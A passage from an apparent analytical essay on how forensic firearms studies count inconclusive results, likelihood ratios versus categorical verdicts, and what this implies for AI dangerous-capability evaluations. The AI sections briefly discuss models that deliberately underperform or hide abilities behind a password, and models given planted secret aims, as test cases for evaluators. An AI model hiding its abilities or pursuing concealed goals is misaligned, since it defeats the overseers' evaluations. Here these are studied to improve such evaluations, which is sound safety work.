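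The table leaves out the few items that examiners found unsuitable or didn't grade properly.

| Comparison | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 76.6% | 20.5% | 2.9% |
| Bullets, different guns | 0.7% | 65.5% | 33.8% |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 74.4% | 23.9% | 1.8% |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 0.9% | 50.6% | 48.5% |

Chumbley and colleagues counted inconclusive results in the total but not as errors. After allowing for differences between examiners, they estimated a false-positive rate of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The false-negative rates, where examiners ruled out a real match, were 2.87% and 1.87%. Thirteen of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 errors.

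Researchers later sent 105 of the examiners some of the same items again, with new labels. In *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, Dorfman and Valliant (2022) report that examiners repeated their first answer about bullets 79% of the time when one gun had fired them and 65% when two had. For cartridge cases, the figures were 76% and 62%.

Examiners also disagreed with one another about when to answer "inconclusive". *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) reports that some examiners never gave that answer about bullets, while others gave it more than 90% of the time. On most bullet comparisons, between a quarter and three-quarters of the examiners who saw them answered "inconclusive". If the marks alone had determined the answer, examiners would have agreed much more often.

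### Three error rates from the same answers

Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets fired from different guns and report 1 false identification, 34 eliminations and 65 inconclusive results. These figures are close to the FBI/Ames results for bullets.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1 / 100 | 1% |
| Leave them out | 1 / 35 | 2.9% |
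| Count them as errors | 66 / 100 | 66% |

The same thing would happen with the invented hacking test from earlier, on which no single cutoff makes both kinds of error rare. Suppose the tester calls a model dangerous if it scores 70 or above, safe if it scores 30 or below, and records anything in between as inconclusive. If inconclusive results count as correct, both error rates fall to 0.1%, even though the test is no better than before and the tester reaches no verdict on 84% of the models.

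### The case for each method

Chumbley and colleagues defend counting inconclusives as acceptable answers. Bullets and cartridge cases don't always carry enough marks for a firm conclusion, and when they don't, the right answer is "inconclusive". An examiner who had to choose would be guessing. This is a good reason not to blame examiners for every inconclusive, but it doesn't justify using the resulting error rate as a measure of skill, because an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have an error rate of zero.

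PCAST left inconclusives out because fingerprint or firearms evidence against a defendant usually comes from a firm conclusion, so jurors need to know how reliable firm conclusions are. Luby and Kadane cite Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler as also defending this method. But it can give absurd results when laboratories have different rules. Some, including the FBI's, don't let examiners eliminate a gun from fine marks unless they have the gun itself. Luby and Kadane looked separately at examiners in the study who had never made such an elimination. These examiners' false-positive rate for bullets was 0.4% with inconclusives counted as correct and 100% with inconclusives left out, because their only firm answers about bullets from different guns were false identifications.

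Counting inconclusives as errors makes more sense when measuring the whole process. Heike Hofmann, Susan Vanderplas and Alicia Carriquiry distinguish the examiner's error rate, in which inconclusives can count as correct, from the process's error rate, in which they count as errors. CSAFE's *Treatment of Inconclusives in the AFTE Range of Conclusions* (2020), a summary by the US research centre that funded the work, says the three researchers also proposed counting inconclusives as eliminations. On this view, an examiner who can't identify a gun has failed to link it to the crime. Counting them this way for the FBI/Ames bullets leaves the false-positive rate at 0.7% but raises the false-negative rate from 2.9% to 23.4%.

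The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that an inconclusive answer can be correct or mistaken, depending on how clear the marks are. They suggest asking a panel of experts beforehand which pairs are truly inconclusive, or using the majority answer in the study. Critics reply that the majority can also be wrong.

Dorfman and Valliant hope that measurement will eventually provide a better standard. They describe a study of one type of mark in which an algorithm using three-dimensional images gave a firm answer for every pair, with an error rate of 1.25%. Examiners who looked at some of the same pairs called 28% of them inconclusive. If the algorithm is the standard, all of those inconclusives were mistakes, because the marks contained enough information to decide. They hesitate to generalise from such a narrow study, and they accept that most inconclusives in real cases reflect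 the limits of the method. But they regard inconclusives in a study as potential errors, because an examiner may be avoiding a question that he or she would answer, perhaps wrongly, in a real case.

### Dividing the blame between examiners and bullets

Luby and Kadane try to estimate how many inconclusives are due to the examiners. Suppose eight examiners each look at the same four pairs of bullets, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners gave all of those answers and the other six gave none, the inconclusives are due to the examiners. If all eight were unable to decide about one pair but reached a conclusion on the other three, the inconclusives are due to that pair.

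In real studies both play a part, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the rate of inconclusives varies between examiners and how much it varies between pairs:

r = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between pairs)

They then count that share of the inconclusives as failures:

failure rate = (wrong answers + r × inconclusives) / all answers

They also use a statistical model to account for examiners seeing different pairs. For examiners who sometimes made eliminations based on fine marks, the model gives an r of 0.87 and a failure rate of 51% on bullets from different guns, compared with an error rate of 0.8% when inconclusives count as correct. In an earlier FBI study of fingerprints, r was only 0.20 for prints from different fingers, and the failure rate was 4.2%, compared with an error rate of 0.1%. Fingerprint examiners agreed much more about which pairs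 they couldn't decide.

This method is fairer than treating all inconclusives alike, but it uses disagreement among examiners to measure error, and the two can differ. If every laboratory banned eliminations, examiners would all answer "inconclusive", and the formula would attribute those answers to the bullets rather than the rule. The method's estimates are also unstable for some groups. Among examiners who never eliminated a gun on the basis of fine marks, r for different guns is 0.25 in the raw data and 0.995 in the model, so the failure rate could be 26% or over 99%.

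In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) recommend a simpler approach that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medical tests. Researchers calculate the error rate twice, counting every inconclusive result first as an identification and then as an elimination. For the FBI/Ames cartridge cases, this gives a false-positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4%. A range that wide doesn't help a juror much, but it shows how little the study can establish without further assumptions.

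Publishing the full table of answers seems better than choosing any one rate, because different readers need different rates. A juror who hears an identification wants to know how often identifications are wrong. In the FBI/Ames study, 20 of the 1,096 bullet identifications (1.8%) were wrong, though this figure would change with the share of true matches among the pairs. A police chief deciding whether to pay for the service would care more about how often it produces a conclusive answer.

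The full table also shows that an inconclusive result is itself evidence. Examiners called bullet comparisons inconclusive three times as often when the bullets came from different guns as when they came from the same gun. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, found the same tendency and concluded that inconclusive results help to predict innocence. Cramer (2023), in *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, reports the complaint that examiners are failing to report evidence that favours the defence. A jury could easily take "inconclusive" to mean that the suspect's gun might well have fired the bullet, when the result makes this less likely.

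### Volunteers, missing answers and too few guns

Critics also doubt that the answers in these studies represent ordinary work. The examiners were volunteers, and many dropped out. Of the 256 who received a first packet in the FBI/Ames study, 32% never returned any results and another 32% stopped before completing all six mailings. The organisers attributed the dropout largely to busy schedules, but Dorfman and Valliant point out that this explanation assumes busy examiners make mistakes at the same rate as everyone else.

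Cuellar and colleagues reviewed 28 black-box studies and judged all of them too flawed to be valid. One flaw is in how the researchers calculated their margins of error. The FBI/Ames study included thousands of comparisons, but its cartridge cases came from only 37 guns, and some guns are much harder to distinguish than others. Among 27 pistols of the same model, the share of correct eliminations ranged from 26% to 86%. The published 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate had an upper limit of 1.57%. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval allowing for differences between guns would include rates of 18% or more.

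Examiners reply that the studies are harder than their normal work. In a real case, they can often fire the suspect's gun again and examine its barrel, and they know roughly how long after the crime the gun was recovered. One participant was "very hesitant to eliminate" a pair of samples despite being "very confident" that they came from different guns, because thousands of shots might have separated them. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that the study's error rates may therefore be an upper limit for casework.

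That is plausible for the difficulty of the samples, but examiners in a study also know that someone will check their answers. An "inconclusive" can't count against them under the usual scoring, while a false identification damages the whole profession's reputation. They may therefore be more cautious than in a real case, where they might also know that the police have other evidence against the suspect.

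Expectations can also push examiners the other way. In a small 2012 study described by Dorfman and Valliant, many participants apparently assumed that every bullet had a match, as in earlier studies. For bullets from different guns, participants made 21 false identifications and only 32 eliminations, an error rate of 40% when inconclusive answers are excluded.

Hicklin, Parks and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*, recommend against summarising their study with overall rates, because the rates varied so much with the conditions. The conditions included damage to the bullets and the type of bullet, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

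### Houston's blind tests

Testing examiners without their knowledge is the best way to find out how they behave in real cases. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory independent of the police, has done this since December 2015. Its quality division makes up cases, packages the evidence as the police would, and slips it into the normal workload. Staff sometimes mark bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light so they can later tell which gun fired them.

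*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on a laboratory's first 51 blind test cases. Examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" in 74% of comparisons where the samples came from different guns and 31% where they came from the same gun. The laboratory deliberately chose difficult samples, so these rates may be higher than in its real casework.

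The absence of errors is encouraging, but the sample was small. Only 143 comparisons involved different guns, and examiners reached a firm answer in 37 of them. If the comparisons were independent, zero errors in 143 would rule out false-positive rates above about 2%, and zero in 37 would rule out rates above about 8% among firm answers. The true limits are higher because many comparisons came from the same case and two examiners had to agree on each conclusion.

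Neuman and colleagues don't count inconclusive results as errors. They compare them to blood test results below the detection limit, where a laboratory can't tell whether a drug is present. But they think someone should look into an inconclusive result when the laboratory expected a firm answer, because it could reveal a fault in the process.

Examiners knew that the laboratory ran blind tests, and some learned to recognise the test cases. The laboratory gave them a gift card for correctly guessing that a case was a test and charged them a dollar for a wrong guess. In 2025, Scurich and colleagues, including the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, compared the test cases that examiners had recognised with those they hadn't. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* reports that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they knew a case was a test.

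Scurich called this direct proof that examiners change their behaviour in tests. The evidence is suggestive, but only three of the 11 examiners recognised tests of each type of evidence, and the recognised cases may have differed in other ways. For example, an odd-looking sample could be easier to recognise as a test and harder to judge. Other researchers dispute the findings, and the journal that published the paper has begun investigating concerns about it. Stout himself thinks something different happens when examiners know about the test, but warns that the results might not apply to the roughly 900 examiners nationwide.

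### What an AI developer does with an inconclusive

An evaluation that ends with "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" is inconclusive. A firearms examiner can report an inconclusive result and leave the next step to the police or the court. An AI developer has to decide whether to release the model, so its default for unclear cases determines whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. Anthropic treated one as a pass for Opus 4.6, and OpenAI treated one as a fail for Astra.

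Suppose AI evaluators were as good at recognising dangerous models as the FBI/Ames examiners were at matching bullets. Of 100 dangerous models, they would flag 77, clear 3 and be unable to decide about 20. Of 100 safe models, they would flag 1, clear 34 and be unable to decide about 65.

| Default for unclear cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as dangerous | 66% | 3% |
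| Treat the model as safe | 1% | 23% |

Under the earlier assumptions, 10% of models are dangerous and a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm. Treating unclear cases as dangerous then gives a total loss of 864 units per thousand models, compared with 2,079 for treating them as safe. The cautious default leads to a much smaller loss even though most of the unclear models are safe.

If the developer reported only its firm verdicts, its false-alarm rate would be 2.9% and its miss rate 3.8% whichever default it used, so readers couldn't tell whether it had released the models with inconclusive results or held them back. The developer should therefore count each inconclusive result according to what it then did with the model. It should also report the share of results that were inconclusive, since that shows how much the error rate depends on the default.

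The default also affects incentives. If a developer can release a model without extra safeguards after an inconclusive result, it has little reason to pay for a better test, because a clear answer can only make its position worse. If it must wait to release the model, it has a strong reason to find more evidence, but also a reason to interpret weak evidence as reassuring. A firearms examiner in a study has different incentives, because "inconclusive" is always a safe answer for the examiner.

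### No collection of known dangerous models

The comparison with firearms fails because AI evaluators lack test cases with known answers. Anyone with two guns can make as many test pairs as they like and know for certain which gun fired each bullet. AI evaluators have no collection of models known to be capable of causing a catastrophe, so they can't count how many of them an evaluation would miss. The miss rate of AI threshold decisions is therefore largely unmeasured, and so is the false-alarm rate.

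Waiting for the results of real decisions wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer wrongly clears a model and no terrorist happens to use it, the mistake stays hidden. If a developer wrongly flags a safe model and adds safeguards, the safeguards seem to have worked when no disaster follows. Each company also makes only a few such decisions a year, while a firearms study has thousands of comparisons.

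The question in a capability evaluation is also less precise than whether two bullets came from the same gun, which has a true answer whatever the examiner thinks. Two evaluators who knew exactly what a model can do could still disagree about whether its help to a novice is "meaningful".

Researchers can create substitutes for some of the missing cases:

- **Models with a hidden ability.** Researchers train a model to perform badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. They then ask testers who don't know the password to find out what the model can do.
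- **Models with a planted fault.** Researchers train a model to pursue a secret aim or to misbehave in particular situations, and see whether auditors discover it.
- **Models with a deliberately strengthened ability.** A developer trains a model on dangerous material or removes its tendency to refuse, in a secure setting, and checks that the evaluation flags it.
- **Older models.** A model that the public has used for a long time without serious harm can serve as a probably safe example, which helps to estimate false alarms.
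- **Harmless abilities.** Evaluators judge from short tests whether a model can do a long but harmless project, then let it try.

Some of these could work as blind tests, much like Houston's. A developer could place a model with a hidden ability among ordinary release candidates without telling its evaluators which was which. The evaluators would then follow their normal procedure and either find the ability or miss it.

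However, planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A model trained to respond to a password may hide its skill in an unusually simple way, while a future model that underperforms on purpose might do so in ways nobody thought to imitate. PCAST made a similar point about forensic tests in an addendum to its report: a study validates a method only within the range of problems it tested. Finding hidden knowledge of chemistry in a small model is little evidence that evaluators would find hacking skills in a large one.

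Building enough test models would also be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that an evaluation misses fewer than 10% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to catch 29 out of 29. For fewer than 1%, they would have to catch 299 out of 299. Running one planted model a thousand times doesn't help much, because the test models must differ from one another in ways that matter. Thousands of cartridge cases from 37 guns gave Cuellar and colleagues so little certainty for the same reason.

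Developers can measure consistency without knowing the right answers. A company could give the complete evidence on a model to a second team that hasn't seen the first team's conclusion, and ask whether it would call the model safe, dangerous or unclear. Doing this for every major release would show how often the two teams disagree. In the FBI/Ames study, repeating the comparisons revealed a large amount of disagreement that the published error rates of around 1% did not show.

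## Should an expert report a verdict or the strength of the evidence?

A firearms examiner who reports an "identification" gives the court a verdict, which forensic scientists call a categorical conclusion. The examiner could instead report a likelihood ratio, for example that the marks on a bullet are 100 times more probable if the suspect's gun fired it than if another gun did. Many European laboratories report ratios, while outside DNA cases American examiners mostly give verdicts. AI developers usually give verdicts too. A company that announces its model is below a threshold tells readers its conclusion but not how strong the evidence was.

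### The case for verdicts

A court has to reach a decision, so it needs an answer it can use. Jurors lack the examiner's years of experience comparing bullets. *After Uniqueness* (2018), an article written for judges, notes that lawyers and judges tend to like opinions on how likely two items are to share a source, because that is what the court needs to know.

Verdicts are also easier to check. The criminologist William Thompson points out in *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?* (2018) that researchers can count errors fairly easily when examiners choose from a few categories, but less easily when they report numbers on a continuous scale. An examiner may also correctly judge that the marks are far more probable under one hypothesis without knowing how many times more. A number would then suggest precision that the examiner doesn't have.

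Examiners used to defend verdicts by claiming that every finger and every gun barrel leaves a unique pattern. Some claimed complete certainty and an error rate of zero. PCAST cited the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An FBI examiner linked him with "100 percent certainty" to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but the print was another man's. Even if every finger is unique, smudged prints from two fingers can look alike.

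Most experts now accept that an identification is a decision that the evidence is strong enough. But according to *After Uniqueness*, they have no generally accepted theory of how to make that decision.

### What a verdict assumes

The same article illustrates the difficulty with an example about Elvis Presley. Suppose the police find a fresh bloodstain whose DNA profile is a million times more probable if the blood is Elvis's than if it is a random person's. An examiner who starts from even odds will conclude that the blood is almost certainly his. An examiner who believes that Elvis died in 1977 will put the probability at zero. They agree about the DNA but disagree about whether Elvis could still be alive, which neither has any special ability to judge.

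Ordinary cases involve the same assumption, but it is harder to notice. Suppose an examiner reports an identification whenever the probability that the suspect's gun fired the bullet is at least 99%. If the marks have a likelihood ratio of 100, the probability reaches 99% only if it was already about 50% before anyone looked at the bullet. By reporting an identification, the examiner has assumed that the other evidence was strong enough to make it that high. The examiner has also decided that a 1% chance of a wrong identification is acceptable.

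Advocates of likelihood ratios say that both judgements belong to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence and has the legal authority to decide. Evett, Berger and colleagues (2017) argue in *Finding the way forward for forensic science in the US* that the scientist should assess how probable the observations are under each side's account, and the jury should assess how probable each account is. Jeffrey similarly divided the work between the vaccine laboratory and the physician.

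An examiner could leave out the prior by basing the verdict on the ratio alone, for example by reporting an identification whenever the ratio exceeds 10,000. But then a ratio of 9,900 would produce no identification, while ratios of 10,100 and 10 million would produce the same verdict. The jury would lose most of the information, and the examiner would still have chosen the cutoff.

### The "impossibility" clause in ISO 21043-4

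The international standard ISO 21043-4, published in 2025, allows both. Examiners in every forensic discipline are to assess likelihood ratios, but they may give a categorical opinion if they judge that it would be "impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true". That judgment makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio zero and the ratio infinite, so no other evidence can change the conclusion unless it rules out the examiner's hypothesis completely.

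The legal scholar Kyriakos Kotsoglou and the forensic scientist Alex Biedermann object to this clause in *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (2026). For a bullet, the alternatives include every other gun that could have fired it. An examiner has usually compared the bullet with only one gun, or a few, and rules out the rest without examining them. The standard doesn't specify how many alternatives the examiner must consider, or how carefully. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that this choice depends partly on what is at stake, so an expert in bullets has no special competence to make it. They also worry that jurors who hear a claim of certainty will stop weighing the evidence for themselves.

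A defender of the clause could reply that its strict wording should prevent almost all identifications. The standard's example of a categorical opinion is an exclusion, which is often much easier to justify than an identification. For example, a barrel with five grooves doesn't leave the marks of a barrel with six. Kotsoglou and Biedermann consider this reading too idealistic, because examiners decide for themselves what is impossible. The FBI/Ames study supports their view, since examiners still made false identifications even though the AFTE scale sets a similarly strict standard for making one.

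### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

NIST statisticians Steven Lund and Hari Iyer object in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) that a likelihood ratio also depends on the expert's judgement. Bayes' theorem describes how one person should revise their beliefs using their own prior and likelihood ratio. A juror who multiplies a personal prior by the expert's ratio is combining two people's opinions, and the theory doesn't establish that the juror should do this.

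The two people could easily have different ratios for the same marks. Suppose a given degree of similarity is certain if the suspect's gun fired the bullet, has a 1 in 10,000 chance if an ordinary gun of the same model did, and has a 1 in 50 chance if the factory made the gun just before or after the suspect's. If the suspect's gun didn't fire the bullet, there may be a 1% chance that one of these near-twins did, which makes the ratio about 3,300. If that chance is instead 20%, perhaps because a local shop sold the whole batch, the ratio is about 245. The examiner can't determine that chance from the marks.

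DNA analysts can build on a well-tested theory of inheritance. CSAFE, summarising Lund and Iyer's argument, notes that nobody has a comparable physical or statistical model of how bullets get scratched, so two competent experts may report different ratios. The law professor Michael Risinger called ratios based only on an expert's impressions "numbers from nowhere".

Lund and Iyer would still allow experts to report a ratio, provided they show how much it depends on their assumptions. The expert would calculate the ratio under every model that meets a stated standard of reasonableness, report the range, and repeat this with stricter and looser standards. Lund and Iyer call the result an "uncertainty pyramid" because the range widens as the assumptions become weaker. Some Bayesian statisticians reply that a range makes no sense, because a properly calculated ratio already accounts for all the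 expert's uncertainty. That may be true for the expert's own beliefs, but a juror needs to know whether another reasonable expert would have given a very different number.

In *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), Lund and Iyer explain that a juror should treat an expert's statement as a new piece of evidence, and ask how often experts say such a thing when each hypothesis is true. For example, a fingerprint expert might report a likelihood ratio of one million. If experts report a figure that high for 80% of pairs from the same finger, and wrongly for one in 1,000 pairs from different fingers, the statement should multiply the juror's odds by 800 rather than a million. A juror who doesn't know how often experts are wrong should be cautious about even the strongest opinion.

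Evett and colleagues defend expert judgement by arguing that perfect data never exist. A survey of fibres on clothing, for instance, may come from a different town, an earlier year and people of a different social group. Somebody has to decide whether the survey is relevant to the case, and they think a forensic scientist is best placed to do that. Thompson reports that other advocates of ratios say an examiner who can't assess the two probabilities has no basis for giving a verdict either. That argument is a good answer to people who prefer verdicts, but it doesn't address Lund and Iyer, who want data on how well the expert performs, whichever format the expert uses.

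### Turning verdicts into likelihood ratios

Black-box studies provide some of this data. In *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements*, Ypma (2024) used them to calculate how much each verdict should change a listener's mind. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners reported an identification for 1,076 of 1,429 pairs of bullets from the same gun (75%) and 20 of 2,891 pairs from different guns (0.7%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 109.

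| Type of evidence | Ratio for "identification" | Ratio for "exclusion" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 376 | 1/11 |
| Footwear marks | 113 | 1/7 |
| Bullets | 109 | 1/12 |
| Cartridge cases | 81 | 1/28 |
| Handwriting | 17 | 1/28 |
| Type of bloodstain pattern | 6 | 1/4 |

Even the highest of these ratios can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that a suspect left a fingerprint, as it might if the police found the suspect by searching a database. An identification multiplies those odds by 376, giving 376 to 1,000, or a probability of about 27%. If the other evidence had given odds of 1 to 10, the same identification would raise the probability to about 97%.

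This method also avoids the argument about how to count inconclusive results, because each answer gets its own ratio. For bullets, an "inconclusive" that leans towards elimination has a ratio of about 1/10, almost as strong as the 1/12 for an elimination. That inconclusive result would therefore help a defendant nearly as much as an elimination, if the jury understood what it meant.

Ypma calls the figures "ball-park" estimates. The fingerprint ratio is based on only six false identifications, so sampling error alone could put it anywhere between roughly 170 and 1,000. Some studies deliberately used difficult pairs, which would make the ratios too low for easier cases, and laboratories often have a second examiner check the result. The ratios could also be much too high for difficult cases. If all the false identifications came from the hardest 1% of pairs from different sources, the ratio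 for an identification would be 100 times lower for those pairs, or less than 4 for fingerprints.

Geoffrey Morrison, who researches forensic statistics, raised a related objection in a 2025 letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. He was criticising two other methods of converting verdicts into ratios, but his argument also applies to this one. A court wants to know how reliable a particular examiner is with a particular kind of evidence, but a pooled ratio describes an average examiner across a mixture of conditions. An individual examiner's reliability could differ greatly from that average, since a small minority of the examiners in the FBI/Ames study made almost half of the errors.

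A single examiner rarely has enough test results to calculate an individual ratio, so Morrison proposes starting from the pooled results and updating them as the examiner completes blind tests. For example, a laboratory could treat the pooled rate of false identifications for bullets, about 1 in 145, as one error in 145 tests. An examiner who then made no errors in 200 tests on bullets from different guns would have an estimated rate of 1 in 345. If the examiner correctly identified 75% of true matches, the ratio for an identification would be about 260. With three errors in the 200 tests, it would be about 65. The laboratory would need to do this separately for easy and difficult conditions, or use a statistical model to estimate how much difficulty matters.

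### What people hear

A well-founded likelihood ratio helps only if the people who receive it understand it. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers that tested whether people understand them. In many of the experiments, researchers asked people for the odds of guilt, or of a shared source, before and after they heard the forensic evidence. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio people used.

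Participants nearly always used a likelihood ratio far smaller than the one they were given. When the stated ratio was one million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten. Someone who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 should be 99.9% sure after hearing a ratio of one million, but with an effective ratio of ten would be only about 1% sure. Presenting the evidence in words or as the chance of a random match didn't consistently help. Explaining likelihood ratios also did little in the one study that tested it. Excluding people who had started from even odds, 7 of 232 participants who received the explanation used the ratio correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who didn't receive it.

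Thompson doubts that these results prove people irrational. A juror may suspect that a laboratory mixed up its samples, and if that happens once in 1,000 cases, a likelihood ratio of one million greatly overstates the evidence. In some experiments, people gave the same ratio more weight when it came from DNA than from a shoeprint, which suggests that they were judging how credible the number was, roughly as Lund and Iyer recommend.

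Some laboratories translate ratios into phrases, such as "weak or limited support" for ratios between 1 and 10, but people can misread these phrases. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues describe, 64% of people who heard that the evidence gave weak support to a hypothesis became less inclined to believe it. The share fell to 32% when people saw the whole scale of phrases, and to 13% when they were given a number instead.

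People also confuse the likelihood ratio with the odds that the hypothesis is true, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Evett and colleagues point out that even an American guide that explains DNA statistics to defence lawyers makes this mistake. Training may help. When shown passages from real trials that contained the fallacy, forensic-medicine students accepted them 69% of the time and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

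Verdicts are easy to understand but sound stronger than the evidence behind them. Thompson and his colleagues asked people to judge which statement in each pair was stronger. People considered an examiner's claim to have "identified" a fingerprint about as strong as a 1 in 100,000 chance of a random match, but the black-box data support a likelihood ratio of only a few hundred. This suggests that a verdict conveys the wrong relative strength, though the comparisons don't show how much weight people would give either statement in a trial. Thompson concludes that the formats lay people understand most easily are the hardest to justify.

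### Three ways to report on an AI model

A court separates the expert from the people who decide, but an AI company employs both. The company has to reach a verdict, but its evaluators can leave that to the executives. Outsiders may also want to make a different decision from the same evidence.

Suppose a company's evaluators have tested a model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They could report the result in any of these forms, using invented numbers:

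| Form | Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The model does not meet the threshold." | A cutoff, and with it a prior, a cost for each kind of error and an assumption about who will have access to the model |
| Likelihood ratio | "This result is 20 times as probable for a model below the threshold as for one above it." | Knowledge of how often models on each side would produce this result in the same test |
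| Probability | "There is a 0.6% chance that the model is above the threshold." | The likelihood ratio and a prior, in this case 10% |

The probability is the easiest of the three to use, since readers can compare it with the risk they are willing to accept. At 0.6%, this model would pass under the earlier limit of about 1.1%. But someone who had put the chance of danger at 50% before testing would put it at 4.8% afterward, and would hold the model back. If the company published only the 0.6%, that person couldn't tell how much of it came from the test and how much from the company's optimism. The company could solve this by publishing its prior as well.

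The verdict would be enough by itself if the evidence left no room for doubt, as the clause in ISO 21043-4 requires. Evidence can be that strong when a model is above a threshold, since one clear success proves the ability whatever anyone's prior. For a verdict that a model is below the threshold, the evidence would need to show that a dangerous model could not have scored so low. That is hard to show when better supporting software can raise a score as much as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

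### The missing half of the ratio

Evaluators can't yet calculate the likelihood ratio, although it looks like the natural thing for them to report. They can use older models to estimate roughly what scores to expect from models below the threshold. But without a collection of models known to be dangerous, nobody knows how probable a given score is for a model that gives an attacker serious help.

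The earlier calculations for the invented hacking test assumed that dangerous models average 60 points and safe models average 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. The next table shows how much the likelihood ratio for two scores changes when the assumption about dangerous models changes. A ratio below 0.1 would clear the model under the earlier costs and prior.

| Assumption about dangerous models | Ratio for a score of 40 | Ratio for a score of 20 |
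|---|---|---|
| Average 70, standard deviation 10 | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| Average 60, standard deviation 10 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| Average 50, standard deviation 10 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Average 60, standard deviation 20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average 60, standard deviation 10, but 5% hide their ability and score like safe models | 0.18 | 0.05 |

A score of 40 could be strong evidence of safety or almost none. A score of 20 could be weaker evidence of safety than a score of 40, even though it looks much more reassuring, if dangerous models' scores vary more than safe models' scores, because safe models rarely score that low either. An unusually low score may mean that something went wrong with the test.

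The possibility that a model is hiding its ability limits how low the ratio can go. If 5% of dangerous models would deliberately score like safe ones, the ratio can't fall below 0.05, and if 20% would, it can't fall below 0.2. The developer could then never use this test to clear a model, however poorly the model scored. The evaluators would have to choose that percentage themselves, much as a firearms examiner has to guess the probability that a gun nearly identical to the suspect's was involved.

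The ratio also depends on what evaluators mean by "dangerous", because a model barely over the threshold will tend to score much lower than one far beyond it. Evaluators could report separate ratios for, say, a model that doubles a novice's chance of success and one that multiplies it by ten.

Evaluators could also follow Ypma and measure the strength of their own verdicts. If they performed like the firearms examiners in the previous section's example, they would clear 3 of 100 dangerous models and 34 of 100 safe ones, so a clearance would have a ratio of about 0.09, just below the cutoff of 0.1. To measure the real ratio, they would need to test models with planted abilities. Even if they caught all 30 of 30 such models and cleared 90% of safe ones, the data would still be consistent with a ratio of up to about 0.11. Morrison's objection would also apply, because a result pooled from several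 teams and kinds of danger might be a poor guide to how well one team tests for biological weapons.

### Ranges, verbal scales and expert estimates

A range is the most honest substitute. The evaluators could list their assumptions about dangerous models, as in the table, and report the ratio under each. If every reasonable assumption gives a ratio on the same side of the cutoff, the disagreement about assumptions doesn't affect the decision. If the ratios fall on both sides, readers can see which assumption matters most and what further testing might settle it. But the evaluators still decide which assumptions are reasonable, and a company in a hurry could leave out the awkward ones. A very wide range may also seem useless to an executive who wants an answer, although it means the test hasn't provided one.

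Verbal scales are less useful because they describe a ratio without helping anyone to find it. A common British scale calls any ratio between 10 and 100 "moderate support", which would include the invented ratio of 20. That ratio would be enough to release the model under the earlier assumptions, but someone who started from even odds and considered a miss 900 times as bad as a false alarm would need a ratio of about 900. Neither person could tell from the phrase alone whether the evidence was strong enough. People could also mistake "weak support" for a hypothesis for evidence against it, so a warning that a test weakly supports the view that a model is dangerous might reassure them.

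Evaluators could instead ask experts to estimate the missing probability, but the question would have to be about the evidence: "If a model could seriously help a novice make a weapon, how likely would it be to score this low on our test?" When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it asked whether the model could do a researcher's job, so the answers combined their priors with their reading of the evidence. Experts who answer the narrower question can disagree about how dangerous AI is in general and still agree about what the test shows.

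Such estimates may be badly wrong. In one study that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners' estimates of how common various handwriting features were were off by 20 percentage points on average. If a safe model has a 90% chance of scoring so low, an expert who puts the chance for a dangerous model at 5% gives a ratio of about 0.06, and one who puts it at 25% gives a ratio of about 0.28. An error of that average size would therefore determine whether the company released the model.

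Evett and colleagues favour calibrating experts, which means comparing their judgements with known answers. AI developers could do this with harmless abilities. Experts would estimate how often models fail a short test of a skill despite being able to complete a long project that requires it. The developer would then give models both tasks and compare the actual failure rate with the estimates. Experts whose estimates were accurate would deserve more trust when judging weapons-related abilities, though their accuracy might not carry over.

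## Who answers for a cutoff when one party builds the tool and another uses it?

An evaluator who reports only the strength of the evidence leaves someone else to choose the cutoff. Companies that sell facial recognition software already do this. Their software scores how similar two photographs are, and the customer, often a police force, decides how high the score must be to count as a match. When a match is wrong, the company and the customer can blame each other.

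### Amazon's 80% and 99%

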